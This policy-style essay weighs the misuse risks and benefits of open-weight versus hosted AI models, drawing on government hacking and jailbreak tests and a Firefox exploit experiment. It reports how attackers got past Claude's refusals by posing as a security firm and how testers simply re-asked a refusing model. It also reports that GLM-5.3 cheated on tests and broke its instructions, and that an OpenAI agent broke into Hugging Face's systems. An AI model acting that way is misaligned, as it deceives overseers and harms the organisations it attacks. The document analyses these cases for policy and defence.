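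One of the better cases of open weights being used for influence operations involves Meta's own models. In September 2025 the security firm Recorded Future described a Russian network called CopyCop, which had set up more than 300 fake news sites that year. The firm concluded that the network wrote its articles with uncensored versions of Llama 3 running on its own servers, instead of using Western companies' hosted services. This is fairly good evidence that open weights let propagandists escape supervision, but it tells us little about damage, because the number of sites doesn't measure how many people believed them, and the network could have paid people to write the articles.

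In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that used a language model to generate commands to run on an infected machine. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The software sent its prompts to a copy of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen hosted through Hugging Face. A host could have cut the attackers off, which would not have been possible if they had run the model on their own server. The commands were ordinary ones that a competent hacker would know, so the model probably added little.

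Much of the alarm in 2026 has been about what criminals might do next. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at one simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. These figures show what an attacker could afford, but they don't measure how often attacks have happened.

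### Hosted models and the missing half of the record

Some of the most serious known misuse involved hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers got round the model's refusals by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that Russian and Iranian operators had used for influence campaigns. No documented case involving an open model matches the speed at which Grok produced sexualised images on xAI's own servers.

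Misuse of hosted models is much easier to observe than misuse of private copies, so these cases don't show that hosted models are the greater problem. Anthropic could study the hackers' conversations and then close their accounts. When someone runs a private copy, investigators can usually examine only the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals misuse hosted models and private copies 1,000 times each. If hosts detect and publish 300 of their cases, while investigators trace only 10 of the cases involving private copies, the public record will contain 30 times as much misuse of hosted models, although the true amounts are equal. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many people use each kind.

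Because of this bias, the absence of misuse from the record proves little, though it doesn't follow that a great deal is hidden. The published cases are also skewed, because companies choose which incidents to announce, and announcing that they caught a spy makes them look vigilant. Companies that sell closed models also gain when the public worries about open ones. Starting from the victims would give more reliable figures. Investigators could take a random sample of frauds and break-ins, look for signs of AI in each, and record whether the model was hosted, private or impossible to identify, though the last category might still be the largest.

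The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large panel of experts published in February, reached a similar view. It said that open weights benefit researchers and businesses, especially those with few resources. But outsiders can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring them, so misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

### What governments found when they tested the models

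Tests avoid this bias, since an official can download an open model and try to misuse it. CAISI began in 2025 by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese models were far more vulnerable to hijacking by prompt injection and to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its refusals. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

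The next year's results were better for agents. CAISI hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When software kept generating new attacks tailored to GLM-5.2, it held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking therefore depends on training, and publishing a model's weights does not make weak resistance unavoidable. One Chinese developer had improved on the earlier DeepSeek results in less than a year.

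GLM-5.2's refusals were less reassuring. It turned down most of 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws and did not mention a crime. A criminal can simply leave out the criminal purpose. The same is true of hosted models up to a point, as the hackers who lied to Claude showed, though the host still had a chance to notice what they were doing. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this result shows only how willing the model was to answer.

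CAISI calls all of these figures a lower bound on misuse, because it tested the model with its refusals intact.

CAISI tested for dangerous skills with two collections of hacking problems. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scores how far the model gets towards taking control. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

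| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Two weeks after publishing these results in July 2026, CAISI released a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British institute. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same round (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models reached that stage for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

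The institutes also let Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so a well-run company would be much harder to break into, though a small firm with old software and no security staff might not be.

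Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this, and AISI found much the same with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers simply asked again.

### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox experiment

On 14 August, Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a standard open-source licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

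The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor, which is a reason to look for confirmation, and there is some. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the open model most capable of hacking, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code more than double that of its predecessor, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports. The scores may still slightly overstate its ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model carried out some multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions.

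An experiment with Firefox comes closer to showing what an ordinary criminal could do with GLM-5.3. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each Firefox version came out and asked it to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt.

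It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The resulting web page could steal a file from anyone who opened it in one of those versions, even if they clicked on nothing. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies hosting the model refused or intervened, even though the researchers differed from criminals only in describing the job as a security exercise.

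This is strong evidence that the capability exists, since the targets were real products. It is weaker evidence of how easily a novice could use it, because the team spent more than $100,000, much of it on building a realistic environment and on early trials. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. The researchers did not attack anyone, and they say they are not judging whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

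The same experiment also helped defenders. For the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the published flaw with another that Mozilla didn't know about. The researchers reported this second flaw, and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October. The researchers advise keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster. Mozilla should follow this advice whatever happens to open weights, because closed models can do this kind of work too.

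Moonshot says it took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from the training data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Yet Ament and colleagues read the company's early results as a sign that the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack. If they are right, the filtering may have made the model less dangerous without making it safe, because a model that is very good at programming can probably work out a lot about breaking programs.

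### Benefits that somebody has measured

Z.ai makes the largest claim for defence. It says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The number is impressive, but it comes from the model's developer, and finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone fixes it.

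The result also doesn't depend on open weights, because Z.ai could have run the search on its own servers. Anthropic's partners found four times as many flaws with a closed model. Open weights do let defenders use a model without the developer having to select them. A volunteer who maintains a small program can download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview.

When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The incident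 supports Delangue's view that open models are useful to a skilled technical company, but it doesn't address Papadatos's concern about organisations that have nobody to run such a model.

Hospitals have a different reason to want open weights: to keep patients' records inside the building. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, researchers at Harvard Medical School tested whether hospitals would have to accept worse answers to do so. They gave 70 difficult published cases to Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared its answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. Llama included the right diagnosis among its suggestions in 70 per cent of cases and GPT-4 in 64 per cent, which makes them about equal given so few cases. The test used written cases and did not show that patients in any hospital did better. But it suggests that hospitals can keep records private without losing much accuracy, at least when the open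 model is nearly as good as the closed one.

Open weights have also helped safety research, though no one has convincingly measured by how much. Some experiments, such as the cheap fine-tuning of Llama 2, require access to the weights. An AISI team that studies the inner workings of models relies on weights for part of its work. For the government tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own machines, so it did not need Z.ai's permission and could be sure which version it was testing.

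Open models give businesses an alternative to depending on a few American companies. But Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, so those firms have exchanged one small group of suppliers for another. The new dependence is milder, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, can't switch off a model that a customer has downloaded, though it could stop publishing new ones. Chatham House opposes a British ban on Chinese models because the cost would fall mostly on companies that can't afford the American laboratories' prices.

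### What one more American model changes

When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, several powerful open models were already available. A defender of the release can argue that this made the added danger very small. A hacker would choose GLM-5.3, which is better documented as a tool for attacks, has fewer than half as many parameters to run, and has a licence with almost no conditions. Meta's own tests in July had shown that Muse Spark 1.1 had little ability at hacking. Withholding the new weights would have left criminals about as well equipped as before. It would also have left law-abiding companies more dependent on Chinese models, some of which are easier to hijack or, as CAISI found with DeepSeek in 2025, repeat false claims by the Chinese Communist Party more often.

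The opposing case starts from the fact that models have different strengths. We can't infer from GLM-5.3's skill at hacking whether Muse Spark Open would help someone make a biological weapon. Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high-risk in that field before safeguards were added, while the published government tests of the Chinese models concentrate on hacking. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 didn't check whether the answers were right. So no government has published a good measurement of how much already available models could help with biological weapons, the danger that worried Meta most. Muse Spark Open was also better than the rivals Meta listed at choosing among many tools, and an attacker could use it for that and another model for the rest.

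Critics can also argue that others can influence Chinese releases. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights and Moonshot filtered its data, so both evidently accept that some caution is appropriate, whether because of the danger or because of how a scandal would look. American companies that publish freely make it harder to ask Chinese companies for more caution. And if Chinese companies decide to keep their best models closed, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, the next American release could become the world's strongest open model.

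Timing affects the answer as much as nationality does. In May 2026 Epoch AI gave Muse Spark 155.1 points on its index of general ability and Kimi K2.6, an open model that came out 12 days later, 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights in April, it would probably have been the best open model or close to it. Epoch AI equates a gap of eight points with a lag of about four months, so a lead of 3.5 points would have shortened the defenders' warning by somewhat less than two months. Meta was no longer ahead when it released the weights of a later version in October. A week later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than even Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's index.

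The defenders of the October release therefore have the better argument on hacking. Neither side can prove its case on biology until someone tests retrained copies of the American and Chinese models in the same way and publishes the results. Nobody in Washington appears to be responsible for that testing. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models before release, but as of August it did not cover open models, according to The Next Web.
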